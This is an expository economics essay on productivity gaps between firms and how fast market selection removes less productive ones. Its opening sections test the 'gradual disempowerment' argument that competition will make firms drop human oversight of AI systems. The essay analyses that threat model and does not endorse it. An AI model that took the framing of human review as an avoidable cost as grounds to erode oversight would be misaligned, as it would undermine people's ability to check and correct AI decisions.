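# Productivity gaps between firms, and how fast markets eliminate the less productive

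## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Firms that make the same product differ in how much output they get from their workers, machines and materials. Economists have spent decades measuring these differences and tracking what happens to the less productive firms. They use the term market selection for the process by which firms grow, shrink or close because of how they perform. Several writers on artificial intelligence have recently argued that competition will push human decision-makers out of companies. Once an AI system can make the decisions, they argue, the people who review and approve its work become an avoidable cost, and firms that keep paying it will lose to firms that don't. How soon that would happen depends partly on how fast a firm loses business to rivals with lower costs, which economists have measured.

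### The argument about firms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known form of the argument. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need human labour and cooperation, and that they would drift away from human interests once machines supplied both, even if no AI system ever rebelled. A short passage on firms argues that as AI systems get better at choosing investments, running supply chains and allocating resources, companies come under pressure to hand them authority as well as routine tasks. A company that keeps strict human oversight (people who review, approve or can stop what its AI systems do) would then probably suffer a significant competitive disadvantage, and might become uncompetitive. The executive summary makes the claim without hedging: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced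 by those who do not."

Kulveit and colleagues argue that oversight puts firms at a large disadvantage because human expertise is harder to scale than AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, and investors will favour businesses that can expand that way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) stresses delay instead. Human decisions are orders of magnitude slower, and a firm that would like to keep some discretion may have to give it up because its rivals have. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which presents a formal model of firms deciding how far to automate, likewise says that no firm can safely hold back when others do not.

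Kulveit and colleagues do not date their "eventually" or give a rate at which firms with human oversight would lose customers or close. The closest they come is quoting a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 40 percent chance that humanity would cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. Their readers have assumed the change would be quick. In a largely approving reply, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that "gradual" still means rather few years. He reported Benjamin Todd's reading of five to ten years, and thought the point of no return could easily come sooner. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, sounded less hurried in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, allowing for a long period in which things are "kind of OK" before people and machines compete for land or power. But he was talking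 about living standards, and people could live comfortably for a long time in an economy whose firms had already replaced them.

Nobody in this exchange derives a speed from the way firms displace one another. The argument depends on that speed, because competition has to displace higher-cost firms within years, before legislators, customers or the firms' owners respond in some other way. If a firm whose overseers add 5 percent to its costs took thirty years to lose half its market, the claim that it would eventually be displaced might still be true, but it would give a government very little information about the next decade.

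### Three ways for a practice to disappear

Imagine an industry of 100 equally large firms, half of which require a person to approve every important decision an AI system makes. Ten years later the industry's total output is the same, but firms with the approval rule produce a quarter of it instead of half. At least three histories fit those figures:

- **Closure.** Twenty-five of the fifty firms with the rule went out of business, and firms without it took over their customers.
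- **Shrinkage.** All fifty are still open and still have the rule, but each sells half as much as before.
- **Abandonment.** Twenty-five firms dropped the rule and carried on at their old size.

Real industries would mix these. New firms that start without the rule would also lower its share, by making the firms that keep it a smaller part of the industry.

Closure and shrinkage are market selection, in which each firm keeps its practice and the industry changes because its mix of firms changes. Abandonment is change within firms. Different things limit how fast each can happen. Selection can go no faster than customers, workers and lenders move from one business to another. A board can abolish an approval step in an afternoon, and may do so without any threat from a rival, since a monopolist also gains by cutting a cost. Selection still affects change within firms, because fear of losing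 the business is one reason managers change how they work. Where selection is slow, they have less reason to fear that loss.

Writers on AI tend to mix selection with abandonment. Kulveit and colleagues describe selection when they write about firms being displaced, and abandonment when they write about pressure to delegate authority. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the firm must give up its discretion and survives by doing so. *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes identical firms and a single period, so no firm can lose out to a better one over time. The whole effect comes from firms automating together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a less visible change within firms, in which checking machine work becomes the bottleneck and a shrinking layer of people takes responsibility for more and more output. Oversight could weaken this way in a company that never formally abolishes it.

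*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) analyzes both processes in a single model. Each worker, human or AI, has a set of task skills and a separate capacity for coordination, which determines how well output per worker holds up as a firm grows. In one numerical example, AI coordination stays just below that of the best human while AI task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its human specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to zero at an AI skill of about 3.30, but the firm survives throughout. In a second example, AI skill stays at 4 while AI coordination rises. At a coordination value of about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, every human-only firm disappears, and specialist employment falls from twelve to zero in one step.

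In that second result, "sudden" means that a small improvement in AI moves the market from one equilibrium to another. The model does not include time, and firms have already finished adjusting in each equilibrium, so the result does not show how long an actual industry would take to make the change. It is therefore weaker support for rapid displacement than it appears. The people displaced in the example are also coders and writers, whose work differs from approving what an AI system does, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

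### From productivity to unit cost

Productivity is output per unit of input. For example, two bakeries, Northside and Southside, might each use four bakers, one oven and the same amounts of flour, power and floor space, at a total cost of $1,000 a day. If Northside bakes 500 loaves a day and Southside bakes 400, Northside is 25 percent more productive. Its loaves cost $2.00 each to make, while Southside's cost $2.50. When two producers pay the same prices for their inputs, the less productive one has a unit cost that is higher by the same proportion.

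The percentage gap between the bakeries depends on which one is the base, because Northside bakes 25 percent more than Southside while Southside bakes only 20 percent less than Northside. Economists avoid this problem by using natural logarithms. The productivity gap is ln(500/400), or 0.22, and the unit-cost gap, ln(2.50/2.00), is also 0.22. A difference of 1 on this scale is one log point. Small gaps are close to percentages, so 0.10 log points is about 10 percent, but large gaps have to be converted. In *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, Syverson (2010) reports an average gap of 0.651 log points between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity in a narrow American manufacturing industry, a ratio of $e^{0.651} = 1.92$.

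Real bakeries do not use identical inputs. If Southside bought a kneading machine, its loaves per baker would rise, but so would its spending on equipment, and a comparison of labour alone would flatter it. Total factor productivity (TFP) counts all the measured inputs together:

$$\text{TFP} = \frac{Y}{K^{\alpha_k}\,L^{\alpha_l}\,M^{\alpha_m}}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $M$ materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent, and researchers often estimate it by the input's share of total cost. TFP is the output that the measured inputs don't explain, and Syverson calls it, in some ways, "a measure of our ignorance". A person who checks an AI system's work counts as labour in this formula, so checking lowers TFP if it adds nothing to output and raises TFP if it prevents enough spoiled work.

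Dividing the number of loaves by inputs gives physical productivity. Most plant records contain sales rather than quantities, and dividing sales by inputs gives revenue productivity, which mixes a producer's efficiency with its prices. Suppose Southside has no nearby competitors and charges $3.00 a loaf, while Northside charges $2.40. Both take in $1,200 a day and make a $200 profit. Their revenue productivity is identical, even though Northside bakes more loaves from the same inputs. Syverson notes that across whole industries, efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue measures tend to understate differences in physical efficiency. A firm whose customers paid extra for human review would, like Southside, produce less from its inputs without being in danger of going out of business.

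The cost handicap of a practice is the percentage by which it raises a firm's unit cost above that of its rivals. If human approval adds $5 to a service that otherwise costs $100, the handicap is 5 percent, or about 0.05 log points, which can be compared with the gaps economists have studied. Delay is harder to express this way, because an insurer that answers a day late may lose the sale without spending more on each policy. Much of the disagreement about AI and firms is over whether oversight is more like a modest increase in the wage bill or a delay that loses most of the business. Markets would eliminate firms that keep oversight at very different speeds in these two cases.

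### Why a less efficient producer should lose ground

Now put both bakeries on the same street, where a loaf sells for $2.40. Northside clears $200 a day and Southside loses $40. Syverson states the general case with a small model in which a producer's profit is

$$\pi_i = R(A_i, L_i, D) - wL_i - f$$

where $R$ is revenue, $A_i$ the producer's productivity, $L_i$ the labour it hires, $D$ the state of the industry, $w$ the wage and $f$ a fixed cost. An extra worker adds more revenue at a more productive firm, so that firm chooses to be larger, and it also earns more. Somewhere down the scale lies a level of productivity at which profit is zero, and producers below it leave. Newcomers, who must spend money to find out how productive they will be, keep arriving until their expected profit only just covers that outlay, and this settles where the cutoff falls. If some misfortune then lowers one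 producer's productivity for good, it shrinks, or closes if it has dropped below the line.

The same model also explains why inefficient firms are so common. The best producer cannot supply everyone, either because its costs rise as it expands or because customers do not see all the products as the same. A firm can therefore stay above the cutoff but well below the best for as long as conditions hold. A cost handicap makes such a firm smaller, but eliminates it only if it was already close to the cutoff. Syverson points out two simplifications that bear directly on the AI argument. The model describes where an industry ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes that a firm is given a level of productivity it cannot change, which rules out abandonment, although, as he says, producers plainly do try to raise their productivity.

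### What plant records make visible

An establishment is a single plant, shop or office, and a firm may own many of them. If a chain of ten bakeries closes its worst branch, an establishment has exited but the firm has not. If the chain instead sells the branch to a competitor who keeps it open, the sale does not count as an exit here, although careless record-keeping could make it look like one. The exit rate is the share of businesses in a group that close within a stated period, so a rate for plants over five years is a poor guide to the rate for firms over one year. Reallocation is the broader term for workers, capital or sales moving from some businesses to others, whether or not any business closes.

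Access to the individual returns behind official statistics made all this measurable. The US Census Bureau, for example, takes a full census of manufacturers every five years, and researchers can link a plant's returns from one census to the next. They can compute its productivity in the first census and see whether it had grown, shrunk or closed by the next. A single year's returns are not enough, because they omit the plants that have already closed, which were less productive on average. According to Syverson, the finding that more productive businesses are more likely to survive hardly varies by country, period or industry.

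The records cover sales, payroll, materials and capital, but they contain much less about how a business is run and seldom show who decides what. To learn about management, the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen needed interviewers to telephone managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries and score each firm on 18 practices. Syverson reports that moving from the bottom quarter of the scores to the top quarter was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. Without such a survey, a researcher who sees a plant's productivity jump between two censuses cannot tell whether the plant dropped a costly practice, bought a better oven or raised its prices.

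## How large productivity gaps between firms are and how long they last

Syverson reports that in the 1977 census of American manufacturing, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity in their industry were on average 1.92 times as productive as plants at the 10th percentile. The census defines industries narrowly (manufactured ice is one), so most plants in each industry make similar products. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.173 log points across industries, so the 90–10 ratio is about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below the average and about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above it. In China and India the average ratio is over 5.

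Output per worker varies much more than TFP. Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, studied about 200,000 plants in 443 industries from the same census. The 90–10 ratio of value added per worker averaged more than 4 to 1. Value added is a plant's sales minus what it spends on materials, parts and energy.

The labour figure is larger partly because some plants have more machinery per worker. Measuring output by value added also magnifies differences. Suppose a bakery buys $60 of flour and power to make $100 of bread, then gets 10 percent more bread from the same inputs. Its sales rise by 10 percent, but its value added rises by 25 percent, from $40 to $50. The TFP gap is therefore a better guide to how much unit costs differ between producers.

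### Newer figures

The Census Bureau and the Department of Labor have produced official statistics on these gaps, the *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*, since 2019. They now cover manufacturing for every year from 1987 to 2021 and retail for every fifth year from 1987 to 2017. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agencies build the manufacturing figures and reports an average 90–10 gap in TFP of 1.078 log points for 1997 to 2016, a ratio of 2.94.

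That is far above the 1977 ratio, but gaps may not have widened by that much, because the agencies sort plants into 86 industries, compared with Syverson's 443, and plants in a broader industry have less in common. The agencies' yearly series is a fairer test, and it shows a modest rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), the average TFP gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles rose from 0.462 log points in 1987 to 0.532 in 2021, or from a ratio of 1.59 to 1.70. When the agencies weight plants by their inputs, so that large plants count for more, the rise is smaller, from 0.457 to 0.489.

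| Source | Period | Percentiles compared | TFP ratio | Ratio of output per worker or hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 1977 | 75th and 25th | 1.34 to 1.56 | 1.9 |
| Syverson (TFP), Syverson (labour) | 1977 | 90th and 10th | 1.92 | over 4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1997–2016 | 75th and 25th | 1.68 | 2.45 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1997–2016 | 90th and 10th | 2.94 | 5.89 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2021 | 75th and 25th | 1.70 | 2.60 |

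A cost handicap of 5 percent is small next to any of these gaps. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, plants' log productivity roughly follows a bell curve. With the 2021 spread, a handicap of 0.05 log points would move a plant from the middle of its industry to about the 45th percentile, and one of 0.20 would move it to about the 31st. Some of the measured spread may be error rather than efficiency, in which case the true spread is narrower and the same handicap would move a plant further down.

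A plant's size, age and location are almost no help in predicting how productive it is relative to others in its industry. Cunningham and colleagues found that size class accounts for 0.4 percent of the variation in TFP within an industry, age for 0.1 percent and state for 0.6 percent.

The productivity gap between the best plants and the rest has grown much faster than the gap between ordinary plants. In the edition of the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, the TFP gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles rose by about 0.40 log points from 1997 to 2016, while the gap between the 75th and 25th rose by about 0.10. The gap between the 10th and 1st percentiles showed no upward trend. Ordinary plants therefore fell further behind the leaders, but how much this hurts them depends on how far the leaders expand or cut their prices.

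Equitable Growth's *Another take on declining productivity growth in high-income countries* reports that the OECD sees widening gaps in labour productivity between firms as a problem in most high-income economies. The article takes these gaps, together with slow productivity growth, as a hint that good methods no longer spread well between firms. But gaps can also widen because of innovation. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which a surge of innovation brings new firms into an industry, productivity gaps widen while they experiment, and the industry's productivity rises after a shakeout. Their own regressions give each view some support. In high-tech manufacturing, wider gaps went with faster growth in output per hour before the 2008 recession, but the relationship disappeared afterwards.

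Retail is the only sector outside manufacturing that the official statistics cover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) measures real sales per hour of work in 27 industries. Its figures are cruder than the manufacturing figures because the retail census does not collect data on capital or distinguish part-time from full-time staff. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, also found large gaps. Only 12 percent of the variation in 2017 was between stores of the same firm, so most of it was between firms. Chains were more productive on average, but almost 20 percent of single-store firms were in the top fifth for productivity.

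*National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) found that the productivity gap between retail stores at the bottom and those in the middle grew from 1987 to 2017. When stores were weighted by employment, however, the spread in the middle of the distribution fell, because a growing share of the work took place in chain stores with similar productivity. Many less productive stores were still open in 2017, but they mattered less to the sector as a whole, a change that a count of surviving businesses would mostly miss.

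### How long a gap lasts

A plant that does badly one year usually does somewhat better the next. When economists regress a plant's productivity on its own productivity a year earlier, Syverson reports, they get coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.8, a plant that is now 0.20 log points (roughly 20 percent) below its industry's average will on average be 0.16 below it next year. If the same fraction of the gap remains every year and nothing else happens, the gap after $t$ years is

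$$g_t = \rho^{\,t} g_0$$

where $g_0$ is the initial gap and $\rho$ the yearly coefficient.

| Years later | Gap if $\rho = 0.6$ | Gap if $\rho = 0.8$ | Gap from a practice the plant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A gap of about 20 percent therefore falls to between 4 and 10 percent after three years and between 3 and 8 percent after four. It halves in 1.4 years at the lower coefficient and 3.1 years at the higher one.

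Productivity gaps within the industry do not narrow overall, because new gains and losses replace the ones that fade. Keeping the spread as wide as it was in 2021 would require a new gain or loss of 0.24 to 0.32 log points at a typical plant every year. Few plants' actual productivity changes that much in a year, so some of the measured change probably comes from errors in the records or from changes in prices.

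The yearly coefficient is also consistent with gaps that don't fade. Suppose that 70 percent of the variation between plants came from permanent differences and 30 percent from flukes that last a single year. The correlation between one year's productivity and the next would be 0.7, in the middle of the range that Syverson reports. The correlation between productivity levels ten years apart would also be 0.7, whereas under steady fading it would be 0.03. Real industries presumably contain both kinds of difference, and separating them requires records that follow the same plants for many years.

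The last column of the table describes a plant whose gap comes from something it does every day. Say that Southside, one of the two bakeries compared earlier, falls 0.20 log points behind because its oven broke and the staff have to learn to use the new one. A third bakery, Westside, is equally far behind because it has a second baker inspect every tray. Southside's gap closes as the staff learn the oven, while Westside's lasts as long as the inspection rule does, unless the bakery gets better at something else.

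Over all years, Southside's shortfalls sum to $0.20/(1-\rho)$, which is 0.5 at the lower coefficient and 1.0 at the higher. Westside loses as much in two and a half to five years and keeps losing after that. A lasting shortfall of only 0.05 log points would match Southside's total in ten to twenty years.

Estimates of how fast less productive plants shrink or close usually start from the productivity gap in a single year, and many of those gaps are temporary, like Southside's. An owner or a bank can wait out a bad spell. A lasting gap of the same measured size should make a plant shrink more over a decade, or make it more likely to close, than such estimates imply, at least if investors and lenders can tell that the gap is lasting.

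### Why customers stay with high-cost producers

Some industries sustain much larger productivity gaps than others. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the beverage plant at the 75th percentile was 3.26 times as productive as the one at the 25th in 2000, and 1.80 times as productive in 2021. In motor vehicle bodies and trailers, the ratio was 1.34 in 2000 and 1.31 in 2021. The beverage category includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits, so part of its gap reflects different production methods. The variety of products also helps high-cost producers such as wineries stay in business, because a buyer who wants a particular wine won't accept a cheaper cola.

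Syverson built a theory on that second point. If all the plants in an industry made interchangeable goods, the most efficient could undercut the rest and drive them out. Several things prevent this. Ice is much the same everywhere, but it is expensive to ship, so distant plants can't undercut local ones. Some buyers want a specialty that mass producers don't make. Others pay extra for name-brand bleach that is chemically identical to generic bleach, or stay with a supplier because it delivers quickly or because they have dealt with its manager for years.

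In his model each plant makes its own variety of the product. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how poorly one variety substitutes for another, and as it approaches zero, buyers care only about the total quantity they get. A plant with a higher unit cost $c_i$ passes half of the difference on to its customers and accepts a lower margin for the other half. Its sales are

$$q_i = K - \frac{c_i}{2\gamma}$$

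where $K$ is the same for every plant in the industry. An extra dollar of unit cost therefore loses the plant $1/(2\gamma)$ units of sales. Where buyers switch easily, $\gamma$ is small and the loss is large. Where they don't, a plant can carry the same handicap and lose few customers.

The plant's profit, after a fixed operating cost $f$, is

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{4\gamma}\left(c^* - c_i + 2\sqrt{\gamma f}\right)^2 - f$$

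which is exactly zero when its cost equals the cutoff $c^*$. Plants with higher costs than that close. As in the simpler model of the two bakeries' street, the arrival of newcomers fixes the cutoff. Syverson shows that poorer substitution raises it, so that less efficient plants can stay open. To see by how much, take the simple case in which $f$ is negligible and newcomers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. The cutoff is then proportional to the cube root of $\gamma$, and doubling $\gamma$ raises the highest cost a plant can survive with by 26 percent.

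A high fixed operating cost lowers the cutoff, because an inefficient plant cannot earn enough to cover it. A high entry cost raises the cutoff, because fewer plants enter and the existing ones face less competition. Syverson also describes related models in which productivity lasts longer from year to year. In these models, a newcomer that turns out to be efficient can expect more years of profit, which draws in more entrants and makes survival harder for everyone else.

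Ready-mixed concrete is a good industry for testing the theory. The product varies little, but it is heavy and begins to set soon after mixing, so plants can sell only to nearby building sites, and the country divides into many separate markets. In an earlier study of these markets, which he summarizes in the 2003 paper, Syverson found that where demand and plants were sparse, productivity gaps were wider and average productivity was lower. In dense markets, where builders could choose among several plants, the lower tail of the productivity distribution was truncated. Because all the plants make the same product, differences in technology between industries cannot explain the pattern.

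Syverson went on to study the 443 industries because a result from one industry might not hold elsewhere. He chose 1977 because a detailed survey of freight shipments from that year let him estimate how far each industry's goods travel. Makers of products that are valuable for their weight can ship them far and compete with distant rivals, while an industry that ships most of its tonnage less than 100 miles consists of local markets. He also measured how varied each industry's products were and how much it spent on advertising. The theory makes no clear prediction about advertising, because it can build loyalty to a brand or tell buyers about a better supplier. Industries with easier substitution had smaller productivity gaps and higher median productivity, and the pattern held after he controlled for several other possible causes.

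Both studies compare markets at a point in time, so neither shows directly how the least productive producers disappeared. In the model, they disappear through closure, because this model too holds each plant's productivity fixed. Syverson notes that in many other models, easy substitution also gives producers more reason to invest in efficiency. Some of the weak plants missing from dense concrete markets may therefore have become more productive rather than closed.

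## Whether measured gaps are real differences in efficiency

TFP is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain, so anything economists measure badly ends up in it. A plant may look 30 percent more productive than its neighbour because it is more efficient, or because it charges more, employs more skilled people or filled in the census form wrongly. The reason matters for market selection, because a mistake on a census form doesn't make a firm lose customers.

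### Prices and markups

Let $r$ be the log of revenue productivity, $q$ the log of physical productivity and $p$ the log of the plant's price relative to its industry's average. Because sales equal quantity times price,

$$r = q + p$$

Researchers divide sales by an industry price index, which removes inflation but not the differences in price between plants, $p$. High markups therefore widen the measured gap if efficient plants charge them and narrow it if inefficient plants do. Southside, for example, could charge a high markup when it had no nearby competitors.

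Since efficient plants usually charge less, sales figures usually show too small a gap. Suppose Southside charges $2.70 a loaf and Northside charges $2.40. The gap in physical productivity is still 0.22 log points, but Northside's price is 0.12 lower, so a researcher who sees only sales finds a gap of about 0.10. Across a whole industry,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,p)$$

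Physical productivity therefore varies more than revenue productivity if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half the variance of prices.

Researchers can test for this in the few industries whose records include quantities. *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion* (White, Reiter and Petrin, 2016) reports that among American box makers in 2002, the plant at the 75th percentile had 1.90 times the physical productivity of the plant at the 25th, but the ratio for revenue productivity was only 1.17.

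Some of that difference may be measurement error. White and colleagues calculate a plant's price by dividing its sales by the quantity it shipped. If a clerk records twice the true quantity, the plant's measured physical productivity doubles and its calculated price halves, while its revenue productivity stays the same. Differences in quality can also distort physical productivity, because a stronger box may take more labour to make and sell for more. Syverson notes that sales can be a better measure of output than quantity where prices fully reflect quality.

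Large gaps also appear among plants whose products vary little in quality. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, who found that for products such as block ice, cement and white bread, American plants at the 90th percentile were about twice as productive as those at the 10th.

### Inputs that the records miss

Most researchers measure labour by counting employees or hours. If labour is 30 percent of a plant's costs and its workers get 20 percent more done per hour than a rival's, the plant's measured productivity is higher by 0.3 × ln 1.2, or about 0.05 log points, even if its methods are no better. If those workers also earn 20 percent more, the plant has no cost advantage. Unmeasured skill widens the gap when the plants that look productive also hire better workers.

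One test is to measure labor by the wage bill instead of hours, assuming that pay reflects skill, and see how far the gap narrows. But Cunningham and colleagues point to theories in which productive firms pay high wages because workers and employers cannot easily find better matches. Part of the extra pay would then come from the firm's efficiency, so treating it all as skill would understate the real gap.

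Capital is harder to measure than labour. Firms' accounts record machines at their purchase price, so after years of inflation a plant with old machines appears to use less capital, and to be more productive, than one that recently bought the same capacity. Researchers try to correct this by adding up each year's investment at constant prices and subtracting depreciation, but they often have to start from the accounting value. The official American statistics also undercount labour by leaving out leased employees, so a plant that relies on them can look more productive than one with the same people on its own payroll.

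Intangible capital, such as software, designs and know-how, raises output but isn't counted as an input, so it widens the measured gap if the leading plants have more of it. To test for this, researchers add research spending, computers or management scores to their regressions and see how much of the gap they explain. A firm with better know-how does make more from the same workers and machines, but it had to pay for the know-how, so its cost advantage over its lifetime is smaller than it appears in the records.

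The exponents in the TFP formula may be wrong as well. Using an industry's average cost shares assumes that its plants share a technology and can adjust their inputs freely. With only capital and labour, and exponents that sum to one, the error in a plant's log productivity is

$$(\alpha - \hat\alpha)(\ln K - \ln L)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true exponent on capital and $\hat\alpha$ the one the researcher uses. If $\hat\alpha$ is 0.1 too low, a plant with twice as much capital per worker as its rival looks 0.07 log points better than it should. Such errors widen the gap if they are unrelated to efficiency, and narrow it if they favour the less efficient plants. As a check, researchers estimate the exponents by regression, with methods that allow for plants choosing their inputs in response to their own productivity. White and colleagues tried this in an earlier version of their work and reached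 the same conclusions about missing data.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

The American census form takes amounts in thousands of dollars, so a manager who writes out the full figure overstates the plant's sales a thousandfold. Random mistakes of this kind usually widen the measured productivity gap, though an error can also move a plant closer to its industry's average.

Census staff look for mistakes by checking that totals add up and that ratios between figures fall within limits set for each industry. They correct suspicious answers, sometimes from tax records or by asking the plant. In *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, Rotemberg and White (2021) compared the plants' original answers with the corrected files for 2002, 2007 and 2012. About 80 percent of plants had at least one figure that the Bureau had changed or filled in, and for about a third the change exceeded 10 percent. The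 corrections halved the standard deviation of revenue productivity. They also cut the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles by almost as much, so the errors were not confined to a few extreme values.

Many researchers deal with errors by dropping the most extreme plants, but this can remove good data. Rotemberg and White found that figures a Census analyst had verified were about twice as common among the plants this rule would drop.

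It is unclear whether the corrected files are closer to the truth, because the Bureau may replace a correct but unusual answer with a typical one. Data cleaning more clearly affects comparisons between countries. India's statistical office does not edit the plants' answers, so part of the gap between the 90–10 ratio of over 5 in China and India and the much lower American figures may come from American data cleaning.

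Missing answers have the opposite effect. White and colleagues found that 79 percent of plants in the 2002 census and 73 percent in 2007 lacked a usable answer for at least one of the figures needed to compute TFP, even after leaving out the smallest plants. The Census Bureau usually replaces a missing answer with an industry average. If the bakeries that answered spend an average of $50,000 per worker on materials, the Bureau enters $500,000 for every bakery with ten workers that left the question blank, which erases the real differences between those bakeries. In the typical industry in 2002, the ratio of materials to sales varied only about a fifth as much among filled-in values as among reported ones.

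White and colleagues instead gave each of these plants a value drawn at random from similar plants. An algorithm found similar plants by repeatedly splitting each industry, for example at 250 employees and then at 500, choosing the splits that left the plants in each group most alike. They filled in the data this way 100 times and averaged the results. This raised the gap in revenue productivity between the 75th and 25th percentiles by an average of 0.162 log points in the 2002 data and 0.123 in the 2007 data. A ratio of 1.50 in the Bureau's 2002 data would become about 1.76.

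That correction is probably too large. When White and colleagues instead dropped the plants with averaged values, the gap rose by less, 0.113 log points in 2002 and 0.076 in 2007. They also tested the algorithm by having it replace reported answers as well as missing ones. This raised the 2002 productivity ratio by 7 percent among concrete plants and 17 percent among ice plants, which suggests that the method itself adds some spread. Even the smaller correction is substantial, but the official American productivity gaps do not include it because Cunningham and colleagues kept the filled-in values.

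### Evidence from management

If part of the gap is real, changing how a plant works should change its productivity. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested this with a randomized trial among large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The researchers approached 66 firms, and 17 agreed to take part, with 28 plants in the trial. An international consultancy spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. It then spent four more months helping the treatment plants adopt as many as they could of 38 standard practices, such as recording why looms broke down and sorting fabric defects by type. Because the researchers assigned firms to treatment or control at random, prices, workers' skill and reporting habits should not have differed systematically between the two groups, although with so few firms some differences could arise by chance.

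The treatment plants increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points and the control plants by 12. Output at the treatment firms rose 9.4 percent relative to the control firms, and TFP rose 16.6 percent. The gains came from scrapping less fabric, leaving looms idle less often, holding less inventory and needing fewer people to mend defects. The 2011 version of the study reported a productivity gain of 11 percent, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

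A 16.6 percent gain is about 0.15 log points, roughly a tenth of the gap implied by a 90–10 ratio of 5. These practices therefore explain only a small part of the differences between plants in India, though the treatment plants still used only about 60 percent of them after the trial.

The inefficient firms in the trial had survived for about 20 years on average. Bloom and colleagues found that many did not know of the practices or did not believe they would help. The researchers estimated that the consulting would normally have cost about $250,000, and later estimated that it raised profit by about $325,000 per plant a year. They believed that badly managed firms survived because constraints on entry and growth limited competition.

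*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes what the researchers found when they returned in 2017. All 17 firms still existed, though one treatment firm was closing because its owner had died. The treatment plants used 46% of the 38 management practices on average, down from 60%, and the control plants used 32%, down from 40%. After adjustment for starting levels, the difference between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. Practices often lapsed when a new plant manager arrived.

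The treatment plants lost about 6 percent of their original improvement in practices each year, whereas plants' measured productivity gaps typically fade by 20 to 40 percent a year. This is some evidence that gaps caused by a firm's way of working last longer than most. It is indirect, because the researchers could not afford to measure TFP again. They found that treatment firms operated 51 percent more looms per employee than control firms in 2017, and inferred from a survey of other local weavers that output per worker was about 35 percent higher.

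A much larger American survey supports the same conclusion, though it did not randomly assign management practices. Bloom and several other economists worked with the Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants, in 2010 and again in 2015, on how they monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff. They matched the answers to the plants' census records. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), they reported that these practices accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending, computing or workers' skills. Well-managed plants may have other advantages that the survey missed, so management itself may not explain all of that 20 percent.

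### Why errors make selection look weaker

The known errors bias published gaps in both directions. Efficient plants' lower prices and the Bureau's averaged values make the gaps too small, while unmeasured skill and most reporting mistakes make them too large. The trial and the figures for simple products make it unlikely that the whole gap is error, but nobody can work out the true gap from the published one. Figures for individual plants are even less reliable, and studies of selection depend on them.

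Suppose researchers want to know how much faster a plant grows for each log point of extra productivity. They observe $m = q + e$, where $q$ is true productivity and $e$ is a random error. If the true effect is $b$, their regression gives on average

$$b \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The estimate is too small because some of the plants recorded as the least productive are ordinary plants with bad data, which survive and grow at ordinary rates. If error makes up a quarter of the variance in measured productivity, the estimate is a quarter below the true effect. The bias could be far larger in the uncorrected census answers. Rotemberg and White found that corrected productivity explained only about a third of the variation in the uncorrected figures within industries. If the corrected figures were exactly right, a regression on the raw ones would give only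 about a third of the true effect.

Filling in missing figures with averages does less harm here, because it removes variation instead of adding noise. Random draws restore the variation, but not the figure that a particular plant failed to report. This may be why the link between productivity and closure weakened when White and colleagues put their random draws into the data of Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson. In the original results, one log point of extra physical productivity was associated with a 4.0 percentage point lower chance of closing before the next census. With the random draws, the difference fell to 2.5 points. White and colleagues call the original results very robust because the relationship kept its sign and remained statistically significant, but they do not explain the drop. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because they used later closure as one of the variables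 for matching similar plants, which should have limited the weakening.

Measurement errors can also make selection look stronger. If a plant overstates its employment one year and reports it correctly the next, it first appears unproductive and then appears to shrink. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking employment growth from separate payroll records, and it largely does not affect studies of plant closure.

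The correction is simple for a practice whose cost is known, because that cost contains no census error. If a quarter of the variance in measured productivity is random error, the added cost should reduce the firm's growth by a third more than the published estimates imply.

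## How much productivity growth comes from reallocation, entry and exit

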